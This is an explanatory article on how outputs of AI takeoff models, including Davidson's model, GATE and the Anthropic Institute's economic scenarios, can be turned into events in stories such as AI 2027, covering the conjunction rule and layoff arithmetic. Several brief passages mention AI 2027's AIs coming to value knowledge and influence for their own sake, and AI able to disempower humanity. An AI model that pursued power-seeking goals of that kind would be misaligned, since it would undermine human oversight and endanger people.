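# Turning the outputs of AI takeoff models into events in a story

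## What does a takeoff model produce, and what does a story need?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest part of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it. A takeoff model links a few quantities, such as spending on computer chips and the share of work that AI can do, and calculates how fast they change and how long the transition takes. Its output is a set of curves, usually with wide error bars.

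Other people, and sometimes the same people, write about those years as a story, with companies, governments and dates. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland gave the reasons for the format in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said that many people will read a scenario to the end and come away feeling that the subject is real, which rarely happens with an abstract argument, and that a critic can point to the particular step that seems wrong.

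A story needs events, but a takeoff model's curves don't contain any. The writer has to get the events from somewhere else, and they may not fit the curves.

### The loop in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, put numbers on what had mostly been a verbal argument. Its model is a feedback loop. Investment pays for chips and for research, and the research yields better chips and algorithms. These raise effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Automating tasks in chip design and algorithm research speeds up both fields, and automating other tasks raises world economic output, which pays for further investment.

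*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the short mathematical account on the model's website, sets out three production functions (equations that calculate output from inputs) for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour, effective compute and the current level of automation. The results set the starting point for the next time step.

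Davidson turns this into a length of time by treating takeoff as a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do everything than to train AI that can do a fifth of everything. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from ten to 100 million plausible, a very wide range for such an important parameter.

To estimate the speed of takeoff, he first assumes that nobody uses AI to improve AI. In a simple calculation, effective compute then grows slightly more than threefold a year and takeoff lasts eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gives twelve. Once AI does part of the research, takeoff shortens from twelve years to about five. He also runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. The median takeoff lasts about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and another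 tenth above 12.5. The website's account gives a median of 3.6 years for the same interval, so the median depends on the version of the model.

### Four outputs

A writer who wants to use such a model will mostly be working with four of its outputs.

The share of tasks automated is the output that people misread most easily. In Open Philanthropy's report, it measures what AI "could readily" do, whether or not anyone has actually made the switch. Under Davidson's definition, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the workflow so that AI does the task in practice, and if they could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority. For AI to readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace every human doing it.

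Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, but he defines them broadly. They include anything a person could in principle do remotely and anything that happens in the brain, such as a plumber looking at a problem and deciding what to do. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so "20%" means a set of tasks that together made up a fifth of the value of cognitive work that year, not a fifth of all jobs or tasks. The measure excludes kinds of work invented later, and he lists this among its weaknesses.

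He defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to cross a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already look transformed. When he wrote, world output was around $100 trillion a year, and about half of that went to human labour. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year, if organisations used it wherever it was profitable.

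Effective compute is easier. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, then one FLOP of training in 2025 is worth ten in 2020. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The three multiply, so their growth rates add. In the best-guess scenario, a training run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36 FLOP produces AI that can perform all of them.

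The AI research speedup is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than without it. AI 2027 calls this the AI R&D progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by imagining a leading AI project that isn't allowed to expand its computing power much, and comparing the project's progress on algorithms with and without AI assistants. If the project makes as much progress in one week with them as it would in five weeks without them, the speedup is 5.

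Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research process. The humans can then give each remaining task twice the attention, and if AI at least keeps pace on its half, the work gets done at least twice as fast. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies the work done by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Davidson applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. His best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise output by up to the cube of this multiplier, with the remaining human tasks preventing a larger increase. Automating half the tasks would then give between 2 and 8 times the output. His guesses for AI research are close to the minimum. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, automating 20% of the cognitive tasks speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8.

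The last output is the growth of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Open Philanthropy's report gives it as a doubling time, alongside doubling times for algorithmic efficiency and for the computation that a dollar buys. These are the medians across the simulation runs, counting back from the year when AI could readily automate every cognitive task:

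| Years before full automation is possible | GWP doubles in | Algorithmic efficiency doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

A doubling time of 21.1 years corresponds to growth of a little over 3% a year, which is about how fast the world economy has grown recently. If the doubling time is 0.7 years, the economy is about 2.7 times as large at the end of a year as at the start. Davidson thinks the model's growth rates are too high because it has no delay between building an AI system and putting it to work.

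### Two later models

Later models differ in what they cover. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps the loop from investment to compute to automation and back, but builds it into a standard model of economic growth and solves for investment, consumption and output. On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group replaced its AI 2027 forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which mainly covers what happens inside a leading AI company. It estimates when AI will reach a series of research milestones, from doing all of the company's coding to outdoing the best humans at nearly everything, and it leaves out automation in the wider economy.

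GATE gives a storyteller a path for the world economy, but it contains no laboratory. The AI Futures Model gives something closer to a plot, because a milestone at least sounds like an event, but it is much less useful for writing about shops, wages or elections.

### What the numbers leave out

The table of doubling times is about as close as Davidson's model comes to a timeline. Davidson took the median separately for each quantity, so the run that supplies the median for GWP is generally not the run that supplies the median for algorithms. A writer who uses the table as the outline of a story and bases a chapter on one row may therefore be describing a world that no single simulation produced.

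The bigger problem is that the table doesn't record anyone's actions. A variable such as the share of tasks automated has a value every year, whether or not anyone notices it. An event is something an observer could date and check, involving actors one can name or at least describe. In an invented example, a model puts the share of tasks that AI could readily automate at 35% in 2031, and in a story set that year an insurance company closes its claims department in May and the employees sue. The 35% is compatible with the closure, but also with the company hiring more claims staff that month, or with its directors never having discussed AI.

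Davidson lists things his framework can predict, such as AI that could readily automate 30% of research and development, or GDP growing at 30% a year. It cannot predict that an AI system understands its own situation or is better than any human at persuasion, though he thinks such things plausibly correlate with what the framework covers. Even the things it can predict are thresholds on a curve, and AI might cross one without anyone remarking on it at the time.

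One part of the model resembles an event, but the model leaves out much of what a story would need to depict it. Davidson has the world "wake up" to the economic potential of AI once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Spending then grows faster, and the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. In a story, this would be the turning point, shown through scenes such as someone watching a demonstration, a board meeting, or a finance minister losing an argument. Davidson mentions that the wake-up might happen because AI companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money, but he says he models neither in detail. He calls his assumptions about investment before and after the wake-up "hacky", and lists the absence of actors' incentives among the model's limitations.

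GATE goes further in this direction. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, with perfect foresight in the basic version, to maximise the value of consumption for one representative household. This avoids arbitrary choices about how AI markets work, but as *GATE* acknowledges, it also removes competition between AI companies, their market power, and any decision to hold a capability back or rush it out. The model also has no prices, wages or interest rates. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. In a story, someone would have to ask a parliament for that money. In its guide to the public version of the model, Epoch AI warns that the outputs are conditional on the user's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

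AI may be able to do a task before people let it. Davidson calls the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff". In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95%, provided that it remains under human control. He expects use to lag because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms that stand to lose will try to block deployment, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions. But he thinks the impact could also come more suddenly if a company keeps its best systems in-house to speed up its own research, then releases something far more capable all at once.

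These reasons give a novelist plenty of material, but almost none of it is in the equations, so the same capability curve supports very different stories. In one, offices empty out over several years while governments argue about it. In another, daily life hardly changes until very late; Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity.

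### Two ways for a story to drift

Drift is a mismatch between the events in a story and what its numbers imply. It arises in two different ways, and a reader needs to tell them apart to judge a story.

Drift at publication means that the plot already departs from its authors' model when the story appears. Often the cause is simply the labour of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecasts went more or less straight into AI 2027, because a writer can adjust such figures late without changing much else. Moving the whole takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting a great deal, so the authors made few such changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, while the story has it in December 2027. The four-month difference is small compared with the forecast's uncertainty, which runs from mid-2027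 to beyond 2100, but anyone could have found it on the first day by comparing the two documents.

Drift after publication occurs when a story agrees with its model at first, but AI capabilities and the events they lead to then arrive at different speeds. A writer might reasonably put mass layoffs in the year when AI becomes able to do half of all cognitive work. If the ability arrives on schedule but employers take another six years to act on it, the scene will be wrong even though the forecast was good. The order of events can also change. In Davidson's model, AI that could add $10 trillion a year to the economy arrives some years before AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. In Open Philanthropy's report, he says that if the interval is measured from when AI *actually* adds the $10 trillion, he expects it to be many years shorter than the model gives, and plausibly negative. A story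 that puts the boom before the danger could therefore have every capability figure right and its two main events in the wrong order, and a check against the model on publication day would not have caught the error.

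## How does a number become an event, and how much must be invented?

Five steps lead from a model's output to a scene in a story. Writers seldom set them out, and a practised one will run several together, but they are easier to check one at a time:

1. Read the value of a variable at a date.
2. State a linking assumption, a claim from outside the model that connects the variable to something people could observe.
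3. Use the assumption to derive an indicator, such as a number of buildings, a price or a sales figure.
4. Choose who acts, where and when.
5. Add other people's reactions, and whatever follows from them.

Someone with better data can correct a misread curve or a bad linking assumption before the story appears, but nobody can check how a particular town will react to a data centre until the date in the story arrives.

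### A data centre in Ohio

AI 2027 comes with a model of the world's supply of AI chips, which Romeo Dean, one of the story's co-authors, built. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, measures that supply in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies mostly used in 2024. He expects factories to turn out 1.65 times as much chip area each year, and each unit of area to become 1.35 times as powerful. Together these make the world's stock of AI computing power grow about 2.25-fold a year. By 2026 it equals 40 million H100s, each of which needs about 700 watts, counting the data centre around it. In Dean's table, that comes to 29 gigawatts, up from 15 in 2025. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

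The writer starts from an increase of 14 gigawatts in one year. Nobody can observe this increase directly, so the writer needs two linking assumptions to turn it into something people can observe.

The first assumption is about where the new capacity goes. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the United States will have about 50 of the world's 60 gigawatts. If the same proportion holds a year earlier, nearly 12 of the 14 new gigawatts are American. The second assumption is that companies put all the new capacity into campuses of one gigawatt each. Dean's model doesn't cover the size of the sites, so the writer has to look up the companies' building plans or guess.

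The resulting indicator is that about a dozen enormous campuses open in the United States in 2026. Anyone with planning records or satellite photographs could check it. But the count depends heavily on the assumed size of each campus. If the average campus needs only 250 megawatts, nearly fifty open, and the story should probably have small construction disputes all around the country instead of a few big ones.

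Up to now, the writer has only done arithmetic on debatable premises. To write a scene, the writer picks a county in Ohio, makes up a company, and schedules a public hearing for an evening in September. The model still rules out some stories, such as one in which sixty one-gigawatt campuses open that year. But it is equally consistent with a story set in Texas in the spring, or one about a company that burns gas on site, never asks for a grid connection, and so never faces that hearing.

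The hearing is packed with residents whose electricity bills have gone up. The commissioners refuse the permit by one vote, a senator takes up the residents' cause, and other counties follow. The model has no variables for any of this, so the writer can't use it to decide whether the vote should go the other way.

The scene can still contradict the model, even if it looks like background detail. If enough counties refuse, the campuses don't open, and the writer's original 14 gigawatts never get used. To keep the story consistent with the model, the writer then has to move the campuses elsewhere, or lower the figure and recalculate everything that depends on it, including how much computing power the AI companies have the following year.

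Some of the model's figures already depend on the story, so even reading off a value is not entirely straightforward. Dean labels each part of his forecast by how well grounded it is. He calls his estimates of worldwide chip production and of who gets the chips uncertain but informed, and says they are relatively independent of AI 2027. His breakdown of how the leading company uses its chips is only a best guess. He warns that this breakdown and his projections of the company's automated research and finances depend far more on AI progressing as fast as it does in AI 2027. The revenue projection, for instance, relies on customers paying high prices for AI that can work as a remote employee, so citing it as independent support for the story would be circular.

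### "Late 2026", clause by clause

*AI 2027*'s passage on late 2026, headed "AI Takes Some Jobs", is a reasonable test of how much of a real story comes from each step. It is short, and it comes from the part of the story where the models should help most. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than what follows, partly because the forecast for those years relies heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, when AI is speeding up its own development, it says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

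The passage is mainly about OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the AI race, and its AI system Agent-1. Its three paragraphs divide into 18 clauses, which fall into four classes:

- **Read off**: the clause states a value that a model gives.
- **Derived**: it follows from a model's output and a linking assumption.
- **Chosen**: the writer picked it from a range of possibilities that a model limits.
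- **Invented**: no model has any bearing on it.

"Model" here includes the forecasts that the authors published with the story and the trend lines they extended. The sorting and the count are original to this reference.

| Clause, in paraphrase | Class | Connection to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals seem to be catching up with OpenBrain | Chosen | The authors assume that rivals are 3–9 months behind |
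| OpenBrain pulls ahead again by releasing Agent-1-mini | Chosen | Steady progress makes some new product likely |
| Agent-1-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 | Derived | The price of a given level of ability keeps falling |
| It is easier to adapt to particular uses | Invented | None |
| Most people now expect AI to be the next big thing | Invented | None |
| They disagree about how big | Invented | None |
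| AI has started to take jobs | Derived | AI's abilities, if employers make use of them |
| It has also created jobs | Chosen | AI can't yet do everything |
| The stock market has risen 30% in 2026 | Chosen | AI revenue and investment are growing fast |
| OpenBrain, Nvidia and the best users of AI lead the rise | Chosen | Spending on chips and AI services is growing |
| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Derived | AI's coding ability, if it affects hiring |
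| AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | Derived | Benchmark trends, if benchmarks resemble coursework |
| People who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal | Chosen | AI still needs supervision |
| Business gurus call familiarity with AI the top skill for a résumé | Invented | None |
| Many people fear that AI will take their jobs next | Invented | None |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Invented | None |
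| The Defense Department expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain | Chosen | AI is becoming good at hacking |
| Bureaucracy slows the department down | Invented | None |

That makes four derived clauses, seven chosen and seven invented. None is read off a model.

The figures that come from models are mostly in a box beside the text, which readers can skip. The box lists seven metrics for 2026, such as AI's worldwide power use and OpenBrain's spending on computing. Only some match the model. OpenBrain's computing bill is $40 billion in both the box and Dean's forecast, but its revenue is $35 billion in the box and $45 billion in the forecast.

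A second reader would classify some of the clauses differently. Dean's forecast contains no share prices, so a strict reader could call the 30% rise invented. The same reader might call the price of Agent-1-mini invented, since a general fall in prices doesn't determine what one company charges for one product. The Defense Department's contracts are also hard to classify. In a footnote, "AI 2027" specifies the legal form of the deal but says that this form was chosen to be concrete, with no confidence that it was the most likely. The clause also differs from the April 2025 version, in which the department was only beginning to contract with OpenBrain.

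A more generous reader would not count two of the invented clauses as invented. A small, cheap model is usually easier to adapt, and slow procurement fits Davidson's expectation that the use of AI will lag behind its abilities. The clause about computer science degrees could also count as read off a benchmark trend, if a degree is treated as a kind of benchmark. Depending on which of these changes are accepted, between five and ten clauses are invented and at most one is read off. Dividing the sentences into clauses differently would also change the totals.

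The difficulty of telling the classes apart while reading is more worrying than the count. The passage gives three specific figures for late 2026: a model ten times cheaper, a stock market up 30%, and 10,000 protesters. The first needs an assumption about pricing, the second is one choice from a wide range, and the third isn't based on any model, yet all three look like results. The protest is also the easiest to picture and probably the one a reader will remember.

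### What each detail costs

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable, and nearly always makes it less so. This follows from the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both A and B happen is a future in which A happens, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone.

The chance that a whole passage comes true falls quickly as details are added. Suppose a passage contains five details, each 70% likely, and that they are independent, so whether one comes true doesn't affect the chances of the others. The probability that all five come true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Even if each detail were 90% likely, a passage with 18 independent details would have only about a 15% chance of being entirely right.

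Details in a story are rarely independent. Fear of losing jobs makes a protest more likely, so the probability of both is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If five details at 70% each always occur together or not at all, the probability of the set is 70%, the highest possible. But details can also make each other less likely, as when the counties in a story refuse the data centres that its AI companies rely on. The joint probability can then fall as low as zero. A writer who wants a lot of detail should therefore prefer details that make each other more likely.

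Some of the most important details in AI 2027 were improbable even in its authors' opinion. The plot depends on what its AI systems want, which Lifland told AXRP is very hard to predict, but the authors made themselves pick one answer. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining knowledge and influence. As far as Lifland could remember, the authors had given that possibility perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other specific answer would have been unlikely too.

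This matters because readers often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, when they should judge it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) present experiments in which people break the conjunction rule, which they describe as perhaps the simplest law of probability. In the best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy. Most of them judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge likelihood by how well a description fits, or by how easily an example comes to mind, and "feminist bank teller" fits Linda better than "bank teller" does.

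The experiment most relevant to stories about the future used professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman found this error among experts and lay people, both when one person judged both versions and when separate groups judged one each.

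The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "they suspend relations" as "they suspend relations without an invasion". Someone who saw both statements side by side might read it that way and could then reasonably rate it lower, but the separate groups rule out that explanation. The essay advises counting how many details one's favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

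The forecasters' answers can be read more charitably. Those who read about Poland were given a route to a diplomatic break that the others may not have thought of. In that case, the group with the shorter statement set its estimate too low. A good story helps readers in the same way. If it shows them a plausible route to an outcome they had dismissed, they should raise their estimate of that outcome until it is at least as high as their estimate of the detailed route.

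Psychologists also disagree about how fundamental the error is. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, where the conjunction fallacy is one of three main examples. He sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme, but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings.

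Readers of a scenario can use the same method without taking a side. They can imagine 100 worlds in which AI is as capable by late 2026 as it is in AI 2027, then estimate how many have a large protest against AI in Washington that autumn, and in how many of those about 10,000 people attend. Counting worlds this way makes it hard to give a larger number for the second estimate than for the first.

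*AI 2027* says that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. It is deliberately concrete and quantitative, even though this means depicting only one of many possible futures. The story as a whole is improbable, but that is a poor reason to reject it, because any story with as much detail is improbable, including an accurate account of last year written two years earlier. It makes more sense to ask which details the conclusion depends on. Nothing else in the story has to change if only 2,000 people come to the protest, but the ending may have to change if the AIs turn out to want something else.

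### Too normal

A writer who has taken the conjunction rule to heart may decide to play it safe, and put down whatever is most likely to happen each month. Lifland explained to AXRP why this goes wrong as well. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something really wild happens. In any given month, it most likely won't, so the careful writer leaves it out, and does so again the next month and the one after that. But the probability of at least one such event within 24 months is

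1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

and over five years it is 84%. Every month in the story is the likeliest version of that month, and yet the story as a whole is calmer than the world will probably be.

A weighted coin shows the same thing more clearly. If it lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the better guess on every toss, but nobody will ever see that sequence. A typical run has about thirty tails, so a realistic description of one has to include some tails, even though the writer can't know where they belong.

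AI 2027 was written one period at a time, which makes it easy to fall into this trap because the writer decides separately what happens in each period. The writer can add a surprise, but must then choose which one. Suppose the monthly 3% is divided equally among twenty possibilities, such as a war, a financial crash and an unexpected scientific discovery. Each then has less than a 4% chance of happening within two years. A story with no surprise would be wrong slightly more than half the time, while a story that includes a particular one of the twenty would be wrong about 96% of the time. The second story may well give readers a better idea of what those two years would be like, but a critic will find it much easier to attack.

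Lifland described the authors' response to this as a compromise. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen, while "somewhat" avoiding a version that was too normal. They generally wrote what they thought most likely on the points he considered most important: when AI takes off, whether it shares human goals and how far governments get involved. They then filled in many details they knew to be unlikely. He admitted they had never worked out exactly what they were optimising for. He also thought they had probably been too cautious and should have included more wild events, though he could see that each one would have given critics something to attack.

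This partly concedes a common complaint about AI 2027, that it runs too smoothly. In the story, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's AI systems and a whistleblower leaks a damning memo to the *New York Times*, but both shocks come from the AI race itself. Nothing from outside the race, such as a recession or a fire at a chip factory, delays OpenBrain's research before the story splits into its two endings.

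A story without surprises also tends to have AI arriving too early, because although some surprises would speed AI up, it is easier to think of ones that would delay it. In a note added in November 2025, *AI 2027* explains that when the story was published, 2027 was its authors' mode (the single most likely year) for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. That gap is what one would expect if delays are more common than accelerations. It also means that even if the forecast was exactly right, AI was more likely than not to arrive later than it does in the story.

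## What does a share of tasks automated imply for jobs and layoffs?

AI 2027's claim that AI has started to take jobs by late 2026 depends on employers making use of what AI can do, and that condition covers a whole chain of linking assumptions. Suppose that in some year AI can do 20% of tasks. To get from there to a layoff, a writer has to decide:

1. how much of the 20% firms actually hand over to AI
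2. how tasks combine into jobs, since employers dismiss people and not tasks
3. how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper
4. how many workers would have left anyway
5. what employers announce, and what reason they give

### An invented company

The numbers in this example are invented, except the rate at which workers leave. A company has 1,000 office workers. AI can do 20% of their work, measured in hours, and the company uses it for half of that. Each unit of output then needs 10% less human labour. If sales stayed the same, the company would need 900 people.

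Sales may well rise, because a company with lower costs can cut its prices. If it sells 5% more, the share of its original workforce that it needs is

0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945

and employment falls by 5.5%, or 55 people. If it sells 11% more, the share is 0.90 × 1.11 = 0.999, and only one job goes.

Both responses are plausible. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 10%. An 11% rise in sales then means customers spend about as much in total as before, and a 5% rise means they spend somewhat less. If the lower price makes people want much more of the product, sales could grow by more than 11% and the company would have to hire. A writer also needs to know where the new customers come from, because if they used to buy from a competitor, the job losses have only moved to that competitor.

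Even in the version with 55 surplus workers, the company may not need to dismiss anyone. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that, in normal times, about 11% of American workers leave a job and become unemployed each year. For office and professional workers, the rate is 0.63% a month, or roughly 7.5% a year. The paper calls this the quit rate, although some of these people must have lost their jobs involuntarily. The rate also excludes everyone who retires or goes straight to another employer, so the number of ordinary departures is probably higher.

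At 7.5% a year, about 75 of the company's 1,000 workers leave within twelve months. It replaces 20 of them and leaves the other 55 posts empty. If the managers want the whole reduction within three months, only about 19 people will have left by then, and another 36 have to go. Layoffs therefore depend on how fast the need for labour falls, as well as how far. Korinek and colleagues build the same logic into their model, month by month:

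layoffs = surplus workers − workers who quit (or zero, if more quit than are surplus)

The example assumes that if AI does a tenth of everyone's work, the company can manage with a tenth fewer people, which ignores how tasks combine into jobs. The assumption is realistic in a call centre where a hundred people do the same thing, but much less so on a hospital ward. i-SCOOP, a website that summarised the Anthropic research, repeats Anthropic's example of a nurse. AI could chart vital signs and order supplies by itself, and help to draft discharge instructions. The nurse would still bathe patients, and would have the new task of checking how well the AI decides which patients are most urgent. Although AI would take over part of the job, the hospital would still need the nurse to do the rest.

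Which tasks are automated also matters. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson, who find that a job requires more expertise and pays better when machines take over its simple tasks, and that the reverse happens when they take over the difficult ones. In the example, a takeoff model gives the same 20% whether machines take over the dullest fifth of everybody's week or the entire jobs of 200 people.

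### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. It helps a storyteller because it connects a path for AI's abilities to unemployment, wages and output, and states most of the linking assumptions as numbers.

The calculation starts with the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Korinek and colleagues multiply this by a diffusion share, the fraction of the time that people actually use AI when one of those tasks comes up. In their "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by the start of 2030 and people use it 40% of the time, so AI is involved in 12% of all the work done. It makes that work about 57% more productive. Labour initially receives 60% of national income, and the gain in the economy's overall productivity is approximately

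0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57.

The effect on workers depends on whether AI does a task alone or helps a person to do it. When AI takes over a task completely, all the wages the task used to earn go to the owners of capital, even if the saving is tiny. New tasks for people return some of this income to workers. When AI only helps, each task needs less labour, but the work also becomes cheaper, so more of it gets done. Korinek and colleagues assume that about half the labour saved this way goes into doing more of the same task.

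The model divides workers into two groups. AI affects only the cognitive group, which covers management, professional, sales and office jobs and makes up 62.4% of US employment. As the need for cognitive workers falls, some have to find other work, for example as electricians or care assistants. Unemployment rises if they leave cognitive jobs faster than other occupations hire them.

These are the three scenarios at the start of 2030:

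| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
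| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The task shares in the table are easy to confuse with Davidson's, which count only cognitive work and measure what AI could readily do. The 12% in the substantial scenario is a share of all work, or roughly 20% of what cognitive workers did in 2025. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of their work. A writer who matches Davidson's "20% of tasks" to a column in the table could choose the wrong scenario.

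In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by only 3.9% in three and a half years, or about 1.1% a year. About 7.5% of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal year, so employers could, on average, make the whole reduction by leaving one vacancy in seven unfilled. Unemployment among cognitive workers still rises, from 2.9% to 4.5%, because those who leave have fewer openings to apply for. A story set in this world could have a worsening job market with hardly any layoffs.

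Relying on attrition would be much harder in the extreme scenario. Cognitive employment falls by more than 6% a year on average, and most of the fall comes after 2027. People also become reluctant to quit when there are no other jobs to move to, so attrition slows as employers need more of it.

### How much of the unemployment comes from AI's abilities?

The extreme scenario assumes more capable AI than the modest one, and it also assumes that unemployed workers find it harder to move between occupational groups. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work moves between the cognitive group and the other occupations. To match this, Korinek and colleagues assume that searching for a job in the other group is 17% as effective as searching in one's own. They keep this figure in the modest scenario but lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.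 They argue that a manager or engineer finds it harder to switch than a salesperson does, and that switching gets harder still when many people try at once. Their argument is reasonable, but AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure the effect.

One assumption works in the opposite direction. Each month, the growing occupations advertise a tenth of the jobs they need to fill in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one. Because so many assumptions change between the scenarios, a writer can't attribute the 17.9% unemployment only to the share of tasks automated.

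The speed at which pay adjusts matters even more. By default, half of the gap between cognitive workers' pay and the level that would keep them all employed closes each year, but Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't agree on this speed. When they rerun the extreme scenario with pay that adjusts at once, cognitive wages end 42.2% lower than they would have been without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. When closing half the gap takes seven years, wages end 2.8% higher than they would have been without AI, and unemployment reaches 24%. AI's abilities and adoption are the same in both runs, but an accountant in the first keeps her job and can no longer afford her mortgage, while in the second her salary is fine and about a quarter of her profession is out of work.

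Korinek and colleagues also try a less favourable version of the substantial scenario, with AI still doing 12% of tasks. They use the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job search, and make capital slower to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP, whereas it rises slightly in the original scenario.

The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, and any further job losses caused by unemployed people spending less. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is why it stops at 2030. It has no individual firms, so nothing in it corresponds to a company announcing a layoff.

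Anthropic, which published the paper, sells the technology in question, and the estimate of how many tasks AI affects today comes from records of how people use Claude. The researchers also used Claude as an assistant. Anthropic benefits if people expect AI to transform the economy, but it also benefits if they expect the disruption to be manageable, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Korinek and colleagues thank many outside economists for comments, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect is close to the modest scenario. They say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

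In a survey of 10,980 American adults, the median respondent thought that someone displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with roughly three months for a normal search. Feeding people's answers into the model typically gives results close to the substantial scenario.

### What has happened so far

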